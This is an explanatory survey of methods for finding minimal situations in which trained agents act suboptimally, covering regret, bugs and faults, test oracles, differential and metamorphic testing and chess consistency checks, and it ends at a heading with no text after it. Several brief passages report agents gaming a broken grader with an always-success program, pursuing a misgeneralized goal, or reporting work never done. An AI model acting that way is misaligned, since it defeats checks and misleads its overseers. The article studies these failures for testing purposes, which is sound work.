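# Finding the smallest cases in which a trained agent behaves irrationally

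## What is tested, and what makes a failure irrational

A trained agent is a program that learned how to act from rewards or examples, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models that operate software are all trained agents. Most tests of these agents produce an average score over many tasks. A narrower kind of testing looks for particular situations where the agent acts badly although it could have acted well, preferably situations small enough for a person to understand at a glance. This work draws on software testing, automated planning (the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal) and the economic theory of choice. These fields sometimes use the same word for different things.

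### Policies, traces and value

The usual model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes its four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward that assigns a number to taking an action in a state, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed, and is now usually a neural network. Running the policy from a starting state produces a trace, which records the states or observations and the actions taken.

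The value of a policy from a given state is the total reward it is expected to collect from there onward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines regret as the best value achievable from the state minus the policy's value there. Regret is zero when no policy could achieve a higher value from that state.

When judging whether an agent is irrational, a fair "best" value is one set by a policy that sees only what the agent saw. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead compares the agent with the "best policy in hindsight", which knows the true environment. A driver who has to guess which of two bridges is open will sometimes guess wrong, and will then have regret against a policy that knows which one is open, without having chosen foolishly.

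A language model that calls tools fits the same scheme. It rarely sees the whole state of the world, so it acts on its history. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines such an agent's policy as a map from everything observed and done so far to a probability distribution over next actions, which are mostly stretches of text. A tool call is an action, and the tool's reply is an observation. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) defines the policy as the model combined with its scaffold, the surrounding code that writes prompts, routes tool calls and manages memory. It treats the tools as part of the environment. A failure in this kind of test is therefore a failure of the model and scaffold together, and changing either might remove it.

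### What an average hides

A policy that fails in one situation out of a thousand scores 99.9%, whether that situation is a hard puzzle or an empty road. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a mean success rate does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often at random, or a formatting slip from a deleted file. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine after averaging.

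Models can be unreliable even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly, typically in about a minute. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model answered all four variants correctly four times each.

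That drop is smaller than chance would produce. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power 16). The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, where a search can find them. The rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, and tested single answers without tools.

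### Failure, bug and fault

A failure is a run that ends in an outcome the tester has declared unacceptable, whatever the cause. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues) criticizes earlier policy testing, which mostly looked for failures by steering the environment until something went wrong, even where no policy could have prevented it. The paper instead defines a bug as a state from which the policy does worse than some other available policy would. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) adds the fault, a single decision that takes the agent from a state where it can still guarantee avoiding failure to one where it cannot.

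A small example, simplified from a benchmark of Jain and colleagues, shows how these differ. A truck drives in one direction along positions 0 to 10. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 (never below zero) and then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if it passes 10, and its goal is to stop anywhere from 8 to 10. A truck at speed v that brakes at every step still moves (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v × (v − 1)/2 positions before stopping. A state is therefore safe exactly when position + v × (v − 1)/2 is at most 10.

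The policy under test accelerates four times, then brakes and crashes:

| Position, speed | Where full braking would stop the truck | What the policy does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | accelerates | bug |
| (1, 1) | 1 | accelerates | bug |
| (3, 2) | 4 | accelerates | bug |
| (6, 3) | 9 | accelerates | bug, and the decision is a fault |
| (10, 4) | 16, past the end | brakes | crash already unavoidable |

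The first four states are all bugs, since another policy could start from any of them and stop in time. Only the acceleration at (6, 3) is a fault. Braking there leads to (8, 2), (9, 1) and a stop at 9, whereas even holding the speed steady leads to (9, 3), from which the truck can no longer stop. The first three accelerations were good choices because they lie on one of the quickest routes to the goal. The last action before the crash is the first one a person sees when reading the trace backwards, but it was not a fault, because the truck could no longer stop in time.

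Steinmetz and colleagues judge a state by everything that follows from it, so they can label it a bug even when the action taken there was right. They defend this choice with a case that amounts to two rooms, each with its own exit, and a policy that always walks to the other room. Each walk belongs to some successful plan (cross over, then leave), yet the policy never gets out. Checking decisions one at a time would miss this failure.

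The verdicts also depend on how the tester models the world. In the original benchmark, acceleration and braking can fail, so a state is safe only if some policy can avoid the crash from there whatever happens. If the brakes could fail any number of times in a row, no moving truck would be safe, and the fault would shift back to the decision to set off at (0, 0). A truck that never moved would pass the test, because the safety objective does not include reaching the goal.

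Papers use the word "fault" differently. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), for example, counts any test input on which the policy fails as a fault, without checking that a better policy existed. Its fault counts therefore measure something different from counts based on Jain and colleagues' definition.

Any of these verdicts needs a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether observed behaviour counts as correct. For the truck, the braking formula is a complete oracle. Most trained policies have no equivalent, and Trinity College Dublin's *Test-Driven RL*, a project description, notes that they come without a specification to test against. Software testers call the lack of a reliable oracle the oracle problem, and *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) treats it as a central difficulty with machine-learning components.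 Steinmetz and colleagues use oracles that confirm some bugs and miss others. An oracle that decided every case would have to solve the planning problem itself, which would make a trained policy unnecessary. With language-model agents, the oracle must also check more than the final answer, because an agent can report work it never did. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) recommends checking such claims against the trace.

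### Irrational by whose objective

Behaviour is irrational in the suboptimal sense when the agent had a better alternative, judged by a stated objective and given what it knew. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses this type of standard, requiring the agent to take the action with the highest expected utility under its own beliefs. An agent can meet this standard even if its beliefs are mistaken.

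The objective, however, may be the designer's, the reward used in training, or the one that the agent seems to pursue, and these can differ. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to write a replacement for a program that checks whether a software version meets a condition. The supplied program was broken and reported success on obviously false comparisons. The agent noticed this and wrote a replacement that reports success on every input. It received full reward because the grader compared the replacement with the broken original. Its regret is therefore zero under the training reward, even though the replacement is worthless for the designer's purpose. The failure is due at least as much to the oracle, which was the broken original, as to the agent.

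Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended objective from the behavioural objective, which is the one an agent appears to optimise. They trained their best-known agent on game levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the far end, whereas an incompetent agent would have died on the way or got stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent was capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

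The distinction matters for risk because incompetence causes accidents, whereas Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. It also affects how to fix the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. Improving that model should fix incompetence, but if the agent's goal is wrong, the improvement makes the agent better at reaching that goal.

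The tester has to state an objective in advance and defend it, because the objective cannot be inferred from the agent's behaviour without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in work on human preferences, but their construction applies to any policy. Define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does in each state and 0 for everything else, and the policy is optimal. Under such a reward, even the crash of the truck above counts as optimal behaviour. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. As Steinmetz and colleagues observe, the stated objective can be narrower than the training objective. A driving policy learns to save time as well as to avoid collisions, but a test can reasonably check only for collisions.

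### Irrational by no objective at all

Behaviour can also be irrational because the choices contradict one another, so that no single objective explains them all. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea has no consistent ranking of the three drinks. Economists have an exact test for purchases, which *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026) restates. Choosing one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the bundle bought, and the preference is strict if the other bundle was cheaper. A record of purchases fits some utility function (a single scoring of outcomes in which more is better) exactly when no cycle of revealed preferences includes a strict one.

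This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that every policy is optimal for some reward, because the economic test restricts what the scoring may depend on. Tea must be worth the same whether the other cup holds coffee or cocoa. Without that requirement, the cycle is no longer a contradiction. Showing that an agent is inconsistent therefore requires a claim about which differences between situations are irrelevant, even though it doesn't require a stated goal.

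*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that preference cycles were rare in current language models, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000. The models did worst on the rule that adding an irrelevant third option should not change the choice between two others, and those with a strong bias towards an option's position or label broke it most. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether stated preferences extend sensibly to new cases, and its results cast doubt on whether the models hold one coherent set of values.

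Some failures are simply random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models many times on the same tasks and split their error into bias, a steady lean towards a particular wrong outcome, and variance, the scatter between runs. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. The models date from 2025, so the exact shares may be different for newer models. A failure due to variance often disappears on a second try, so one bad run is weak evidence of a contradiction or a wrong goal.

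### What "minimal" can mean

A minimal failing case may be one with the fewest elements in the situation. The benchmark truck also picks up and drops packages. If the crash still happens without the packages, they can be removed, and so can the three steps before (6, 3). A case is 1-minimal when removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear, though the failure might still occur if two were removed together.

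"Minimal" can also refer to the fewest changed decisions that would have prevented the failure. Jain and colleagues count how often a safe alternative policy has to depart from the tested one along any run. For the truck, the count is one if the policy would stop safely by itself after being made to brake at (6, 3). The trace does not show whether it would, because the policy never reached (8, 2).

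For contradictory choices, the measure is the smallest number of choices that must be deleted for the rest to fit one utility function. The Houtman–Maks index, which He and Hu study, is the largest share of choices that can be kept, which is two thirds for the three drinks. These measures can disagree, since a situation with only one obstacle might still require fifty different decisions to get around it.

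### The order of work

An audit starts by stating the objective, the outcomes that count as failures, and what the agent can observe. The tester then searches for situations in which the agent fails, and confirms each failure by showing that an available alternative does better, which rules out unavoidable failures. Next, the tester reduces the situation to what the failure needs, which leaves fewer decisions to examine when looking for the one responsible. Jain and colleagues automate finding failures, confirming them and locating faults in a single pipeline. The tester then reruns the case, with fresh randomness and in close variants, to learn whether the failure recurs. Finally, the tester judges how much of the space of possible situations the search covered, because a search that found nothing may have looked in few places.

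## Checking whether the agent could have done better

Retraining cannot help with a task that no policy could complete, so the tester has to tell a bad policy from an impossible task. For the truck, a one-line formula showed which crashes the policy could have avoided. Most tasks have no such formula, so the tester needs another method.

### What it takes to confirm a bug

Steinmetz and colleagues call a state s a bug when the policy's regret there, |V^π(s) − V*(s)|, is above zero. V^π(s) is the value that policy π achieves from s, and V*(s) is the best achievable value. The tester chooses what the value measures. In the paper's experiments, it is either the cost of reaching the goal (infinite if the policy never reaches it) or 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for not reaching it. The second measure detects only failures to reach the goal, while the first also detects detours.

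One of the two values in the gap is easy to get by running the policy and adding up its cost. The other, V*(s), requires optimal planning, which people train policies to avoid.

Planning research offers many estimates of V* that are quick to compute, but only some of them can confirm a bug. An optimistic bound is a value at least as good as the best achievable, like the straight-line distance for a road trip. A pessimistic bound is no better than the best achievable, usually because it is the cost of a known plan. If the policy's plan costs 12 and the optimistic bound is 7, the optimal cost could be anywhere from 7 to 12, so the policy's plan may already be optimal. Finding a plan that costs 10 would confirm a bug, because it shows that the policy's plan costs at least 2 more than the optimum. The optimistic bound can only show that there is no bug, as a bound of 12 would have done here.

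Comparing two states is a valid way to confirm bugs, but Steinmetz and colleagues prove that it never confirms one the simple test would miss. Suppose the policy needs 10 steps from one state and 30 from a second, while the bounds show that the optimum differs by at most 8 between them. The policy must then be wasting steps from the second state. But to cap the difference at 8, the tester needs a plan from the second state that is at most 8 steps longer than the optimistic bound for the first. That bound is at most 10, so the plan has at most 18 steps, which is already enough for the simple test to confirm the bug.

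The proof covers only bounds. A tester can sometimes show that the agent could have done better without finding a better plan, by using other knowledge of the task, such as that every state is solvable or that one task is an easier version of another.

### Searching for the better plan

Steinmetz and colleagues built two oracles that search for an improvement. One passes the policy's finished plan to Aras, an existing program that looks for a lower-cost variant. The other, Lookahead, tries every short action sequence from the test state and then runs the same policy from each resulting state. If one of these runs has a lower cost than the original, or reaches the goal when the original did not, the test state is a bug. They limited the sequences to two actions because each call to the policy typically took at least 0.2 seconds and runs often lasted hundreds of steps.

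If every action in a task can be undone, every state has a plan that reaches the goal, so the tester can count any failure to reach it as a bug without searching for a plan. When each action has an inverse, the tester can also check costs without a search, because it created the test state by walking there from an earlier one. Suppose the walk costs 3 in either direction, and the policy needs 10 from the earlier state but 20 from the new one. Walking back and starting again would cost only 13, so the policy could have done better.

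The experiments used policies trained with ASNets, a neural network design for planning problems, in ten domains such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Random walks produced up to 200 test states per problem. The table shows average percentages for six domains. The first two columns cover states the policy failed to solve, and the other three cover states it solved, perhaps inefficiently.

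| Domain | Failures where a plan existed | Failures confirmed by Lookahead | Waste confirmed by Lookahead | Waste confirmed by Aras | Waste confirmed by walking back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100.0 | 65.3 | 49.0 | 20.1 | 5.0 |
| Satellite | 100.0 | 88.2 | 70.5 | 37.4 | 1.0 |
| Transport | 100.0 | 97.8 | 37.1 | 48.6 | 1.5 |
| VisitAll | 100.0 | 19.8 | 12.2 | 15.4 | 2.9 |
| Floortile | 4.6 | 0.7 | 33.7 | 49.0 | not applicable |
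| MatchingBlocksworld | 1.1 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 60.0 | not applicable |

The last two domains contain dead ends, and more than 95% of the failures there were unavoidable because the random walks had already reached states from which the goal was unreachable. A tester who only counted failures would have wrongly blamed the policy for these. The confirmed waste is a lower limit on the real amount, since optimal planning was infeasible on most of these problems and the number of better plans the oracles missed is unknown.

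### Running an independent planner on the same task

Mazouni and colleagues note that this line of work assumes an environment whose rules are written down and deterministic. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) drops the first assumption and needs only a simulator. Its tool, AIProbe, uses differential testing, a software engineering method in which two independent programs receive the same input. If their outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. AIProbe compares the trained agent with a search-based planner, which can try the agent's actions in the simulator but does not share the agent's model of the world or its reward. When the planner completes a task safely and the agent does not, AIProbe records an agent error. When both fail, it records an environment error, such as a pallet blocking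 every route through a warehouse.

AIProbe spreads its tests widely by dividing the range of every adjustable quantity into equal bins and sampling from each. The planner then tries action sequences of roughly the length estimated from the distance to the goal, and backs out of unsafe states. If it finds no way to reach the goal, breadth-first search, which tries all sequences in order of length, is supposed to verify that the task is impossible.

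Mehta and colleagues tested agents in five domains: aircraft collision avoidance, three agents that must each occupy a landmark, a two-legged walker on rough ground, the game Flappy Bird, and a grid with patches of lava. Each domain had a standard agent and three deliberately damaged ones, with part of the state hidden, an incomplete reward, or both. The baselines were MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, two tools that generate tests by altering earlier ones and do not check whether a task was possible.

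AIProbe found more distinct failures of the standard agents than either baseline in four of the five domains, although it ran fewer configurations. It averaged 54 failures for the aircraft, against 9 and 17 for the baselines, and 7,880 for the walker, against 126 and 658. The exception was the lava grid, where CureFuzz found about 214,000 and AIProbe about 6,800. These totals include both agent errors and impossible tasks. The planner found that all of AIProbe's lava failures were impossible tasks rather than errors by the standard agent.

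In the aircraft results, the damaged agents surprisingly made fewer errors (96 to 125) than the standard one (263), because they flew faster and so got clear of the other aircraft. The counts are also inconsistent, since 263 errors is far more than the 54 failures of any kind listed in the comparison with the baselines.

A finding of agent error is more reliable than a finding of environment error, because a plan that works proves the task was possible, while a failed search proves it was impossible only if the search tried everything. In Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 configurations. With a limit of 30 minutes each, the planner classed 817 of the game's tasks as impossible, while breadth-first search established only 20. On the lava grid, which is small and discrete, both searches gave the same count of 6,938.

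AIProbe could not classify the walker's failures either way. The walker's physics engine is slightly random, and AIProbe's planner cannot handle a simulator in which the same actions may lead to different results.

### Bad luck and hidden information

In a random world, V^π(s) is an average over everything that might happen, but a single run shows only one outcome. For example, an agent might choose between a road that always takes 20 minutes and one that takes 10 minutes on 95 days out of 100 and 60 minutes on the other five. The second road averages 12.5 minutes, so it is the right choice. On a jammed day, though, a replay on the first road arrives 40 minutes sooner, and an oracle that compared only those two runs would wrongly record a bug.

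Repeatable tests make this mistake easier to make. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes every random event in the simulator. The key makes a failure easy to rerun, but a planner that searches for an alternative under the same key can choose actions that suit random outcomes the agent could not have predicted.

Some planners use hindsight deliberately. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) describes a method that samples possible futures, solves each one as if it were known in advance, and averages the results. The paper also gives examples where the method goes wrong. Averaging the best result for each future never gives a lower value than the best average result a real agent can achieve, because the agent has to act before it knows which future is coming.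 *Hindsight Optimization for Hybrid State and Action MDPs* (Raghavan, Sanner and colleagues) therefore describes hindsight values as upper bounds, so an agent's failure to reach one cannot confirm a bug.

An oracle that sees hidden information can even report a correct decision as a bug. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) describes a game in which the first player either leaves, for a score of −0.6, or stays to play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who cannot see the first player's move. Staying is worth 0 on average, so it is the better choice. An oracle that looks at the hidden move gives the opponent the winning reply every time, so it values staying at −1 and wrongly prefers leaving.

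In a puzzle from *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), an agent stands in the middle of a corridor, and the goal is at one end or the other with equal probability. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the agent can see 2 steps ahead. Its best policy is to pick a side, walk 8 steps until it can see the end, and turn round if the goal is not there. That takes 10 steps when the guess is right and 26 when it is wrong, or 18 on average. A planner that knows the goal's location always takes 10 steps. Compared with that planner, the agent takes 16 extra steps in half of its runs, but no policy that can see only 2 steps ahead does better on average.

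*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) notes that an expert with such privileged information never demonstrates exploration, because it has nothing to find out. An oracle based on that expert would count every exploratory action as wasted.

For a fair comparison, the tester must restrict the alternative policy to what the agent saw, and start both policies from all the situations consistent with the agent's observations, weighted by probability, not just from the real one. The tester must also run both policies many times. Telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 350 runs of each policy, if the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference. If the alternative was chosen as the best of many candidates, part of its lead is luck, so the final comparison also needs fresh random draws.

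AIProbe's planner does not meet this standard when the agent's view is restricted. The damaged lava agent that could not perceive lava failed about 2,100 tasks that the planner solved. These failures are defects for the designer, and a better state representation would fix them, but they do not show that the agent chose badly given what it could perceive.

### Choosing a reference

For a small, fully specified task, an exact solver is the best reference. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* uses one to test language models' claims that an action is suboptimal or a state unsafe. An exact solver misses nothing within its model of the task, so its errors come from inaccuracies in that model. If the model leaves out a hazard, the solver will return alternatives that would fail in reality, giving the tester false alarms.

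When no solver is fast enough, another agent may supply the better alternative, such as one of the many intermediate policies that training produces. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares an ASNets policy with 20 others from the same training process. The other policy can reveal a bug without reaching the goal, as long as it finds a lower-cost route to some state that the tested policy passes through later. Adding this comparison to the best earlier oracle raised the share of unsolved Blocksworld states confirmed as bugs from 48.1% to 75.0%.

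Every such alarm is genuine in these deterministic tasks because it comes with a better plan. But policy comparison can miss many bugs. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it confirmed 6.1% of the unsolved states as bugs when used alone, against 73.2% for the earlier oracle. The Sokoban policies seem to fail on many of the same puzzles, since Sievers and colleagues found that ten of them together solved only 8 of 43, one more than the tested policy solved alone.

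Global rules adopted in June 2026 require automated driving to match or exceed that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The older UN Regulation 157 uses mathematical driver models to separate preventable from unpreventable situations. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compares several such models and finds that far fewer situations count as unpreventable if the model driver anticipates danger.

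*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) proposes methods for separating avoidable from unavoidable crashes in simulated intersections. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) replay each simulated crash with a driver model in place of the tested system, while the other car repeats its movements exactly. They attribute the crash to the system if the model driver avoids it. Their main driver model avoided 88.7% of the crashes their method generated, but only 73.8% were avoided by all three models they tried. The main model avoided between 7.3% and 44.8% of the crashes from three other generators, so most of those crashes were weak evidence against the system.

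Human references can be too lenient or too strict. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested the two UN driver models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in and the human driver braked in time. One model crashed in three of them, so a tester who relied on it would excuse crashes that ordinary drivers avoid. The other braked earlier than the human in 28 cases, so a tester who relied on it could blame a system for reacting as late as a capable driver would. Both models can only brake, so a tester using either would also excuse crashes that a driver could have avoided by steering.

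A hand-written condition is the reference that takes the least computation. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, call a crash avoidable if, at some sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. They compute the stopping distance as v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres, where v is the speed in metres per second, which gives about 32 metres at 20 metres per second. They chose the thresholds themselves and describe the result as weak evidence. The rule gives false alarms because it counts free space to the side as an escape even if the car could not have reached it in time. It also misses some avoidable crashes because it checks only the last two seconds. A car that sped up five seconds before the impact may have had no way out by the time that window opens, like the truck at its last step,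 in which case the rule labels the crash unavoidable.

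## Checking rules that rational behaviour must obey

A tester can sometimes show that a policy acted badly without finding a better plan or knowing the right action. Two runs are enough if their correct outcomes must be related in a known way, called a metamorphic relation, and the observed outcomes violate it. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, give the example of a database query. If a tester loosens the query's conditions and the database returns fewer results than before, it has a bug, even if the tester doesn't know the correct number.

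### Failing the easier of two tasks

Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, applied this idea to whole runs of a policy. They call a state t a relaxation of a state s if t is at least as easy, meaning that for every policy starting from s, some policy starting from t succeeds under all the random events in which the first one succeeds. If the tested policy fails more often from t than from s, then t is a bug.

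To prove this, let P(s) be the tested policy's probability of failing from s, and P*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy achieves from s. By definition, P*(s) ≤ P(s). Since t is at least as easy as s, P*(t) ≤ P*(s). So if P(s) < P(t), then P*(t) < P(t), and some other policy fails less often from t.

In the truck example, suppose the line may end at 10 or at 12, and the goal is to stop anywhere from 8 to the end. The policy accelerates whenever at least 5 positions remain and brakes otherwise. On the shorter line, the truck passes through positions 1, 3, 6 and 8 and stops at 9. On the longer line, 6 positions remain when it reaches position 6, so it accelerates to position 10 at speed 4. Braking then takes it to 13, and it crashes. The actions that stopped the truck at 9 on the shorter line would also have stopped it there on the longer one, so the tester can tell, without the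 braking formula, that the crash was avoidable.

The comparison works only if the policy can observe where the line ends, because otherwise it would take the same actions on both lines. The comparison also depends on the goal having kept its old stopping places. If the goal had moved to positions 10 to 12, stopping at 9 would no longer count, and a success on the shorter line would prove nothing about the longer one.

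Eniser and colleagues tested policies in three games: a car on a two-lane highway, a spacecraft landing on uneven ground (LunarLander) and a two-legged robot on a rough surface. They made a state easier by removing a car, lowering the ground or smoothing the surface, and harder by doing the opposite. For each test state, their tool tried up to 500 harder versions and reported a bug if the policy did better on any of them than on the original. On the highway, where they could compute the exact answer, the tool reported 553.2 bugs on average, compared with 588.7 for the exact method. In LunarLander, a separate search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every failure as a bug would have greatly overstated the number of bugs.

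The changes to the state have to be small. A policy that succeeds in a hard state will almost certainly succeed in a much easier one, so comparing the two reveals nothing.

Earlier work on self-driving cars used rules about single actions, such as driving 25% slower in rain. Eniser and colleagues tried a rule of this type, requiring the policy to choose the same action in the easier state as in the harder state it had solved. With the random events held fixed, this rule found 40.3 highway bugs on average, while comparing outcomes found 71.2. The rule can also raise false alarms, because a different action may be equally good. Knowing how a driver should respond to less traffic also takes much more expertise than knowing that less traffic is easier.

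### Building the comparisons automatically

Eniser and colleagues designed their relaxations by hand. For deterministic planning tasks with written rules, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, compute them. Their program derives a number D(s, t) that limits how the two states can differ in difficulty:

D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t)

Here h* is the lowest cost of any plan from a state. A positive D means t is easier than s by at least D, while a negative D means t is harder by at most |D|. If c is the cost of the tested policy's plan, t is a bug whenever c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t).

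Suppose D is −2, and the policy takes 10 steps from s and 13 from t. The best plan from s has at most 10 steps, and the best plan from t has at most 2 more than that, or 12, so the policy takes at least one unnecessary step from t. The comparison works even though t may be the harder state. Steinmetz and colleagues had proved that comparing two states adds nothing when the tester has only separate bounds on each. D avoids this limitation because it comes from the structure of the task. The program splits the task's variables into small groups, computes a limit for each group and adds the limits.

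Eisenhut and colleagues used D in two methods. The first method changes one variable of the test state at a time and runs the policy from up to ten of the resulting states. The second stores the lowest known cost for every state encountered so far and uses D to pass improvements on to other states. A single good run can then expose bugs in states that the tester checked earlier.

The second method usually did better. In Satellite, a domain about scheduling observations, it confirmed 52.7% of the test states as bugs without any search, against 42.7% for the first method. A search for better plans confirmed 54.5%, and combining the stored costs with that search confirmed 58.1%. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the stored costs alone confirmed only 32.9%, while the search confirmed 84.1% with or without them. The main advantage of the stored costs is speed. In three domains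 where search eventually found more bugs, the stored costs with a short lookahead stayed ahead of the search-based methods for more than half an hour.

### Rules about what the agent predicts

Some agents choose an action by predicting what would follow from each option. Their predictions have to obey the rules of the game, so a tester can check them even when nobody knows the best move. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues did this for an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that produce troops to attack each other's bases. The agent uses a learned model to predict the state of the game 30 seconds after each combination of purchases, and looks two such steps ahead.

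The tester writes query-rules, which are database searches for predictions that should never occur. One kind finds single predicted states, such as one with troops on the field but no building that could have produced them. Another finds predicted steps, such as a base regaining health. A symmetry rule compares two predictions. If the tester swaps the top and bottom lanes in the input, the lanes must also swap in the prediction.

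Lam and colleagues' agent won 80% to 90% of its games against various opponents. They applied such rules to one game that it lost. In 26,540 of the 103,520 steps the agent predicted during that game, the enemy's top base gained more than 5 points of health, which the game does not allow.

These violations prove that the model is wrong, but not that the agent made a bad purchase. If the model overestimates health by the same amount for every option, the ranking of the options may not change. The method also requires states that people can read, so it can't be used on agents such as MuZero, which search over internal representations.

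### Properties that take many runs to check

Christakis and colleagues use the term k-safety property for a condition that a tester can check only by looking at k runs together. For example, a tester needs only one run of a credit model to check that it refuses a loan to a person with no income, but needs two to check that a person who was refused a loan would still be refused if their income fell.

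Checking the LunarLander property takes 20 games. Because the spacecraft's engines are slightly random, the tester plays ten games on the original ground and ten on lower ground, using the same ten sets of random events for both. The policy must land successfully at least as often on the lower ground. If it doesn't, then under at least one set of random events it landed on the original ground but crashed on the lower ground, which is easier.

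Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for models that assess credit, predict reoffending, land the spacecraft, or classify images, speech and hotel reviews. They ran 5,000 tests per property and found violations of 24. Four of the six properties that held did so only because the models almost never used the relevant feature; for example, a credit model that does not use a person's instalment rate cannot respond to it in the wrong direction.

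The violations were also useful for training. Christakis and colleagues trained ten LunarLander policies normally and ten with a guided method that started some practice games from states that had broken a property. They paired each normal run with a guided one and compared the policy with the fewest bugs from each. The guided policy had fewer bugs in eight of the ten pairs and the same number in the other two. When they compared the policies with the highest reward instead, the guided one earned more in nine pairs. The bugs used for training and those counted in the comparison came from the same kind of check, so the result doesn't show whether other kinds of failure also became rarer.

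### Chess positions that must have equal value

Chess engines play far better than people, so no human can reliably judge their evaluations. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, instead looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value. They tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win).

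The forced-move check uses positions with only one legal move. Playing that move cannot change the expected result, so Leela's rating should stay the same once both ratings refer to the same player. Another check rotates or reflects the board, which changes nothing when there are no pawns and neither side can castle. A third swaps the two players' pieces. The last plays the move Leela recommends, since a best move should leave the expected result almost unchanged. The table shows how often the two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

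| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the players | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, occurring in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

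When the engine searched eight times as many positions before answering, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling of boards with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most promising boards. At a higher search setting than the one in the table, this raised the share of boards with differences over 0.5 from 0.05% to 0.2–0.5%. Finding such boards shows that the flaw exists but does not measure how often it would matter in play.

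A violation proves that at least one of the two ratings is wrong, but not which one. The tests on policies are more conclusive, because success on the harder task proves that the easier one was solvable.

### Purchases that contradict each other

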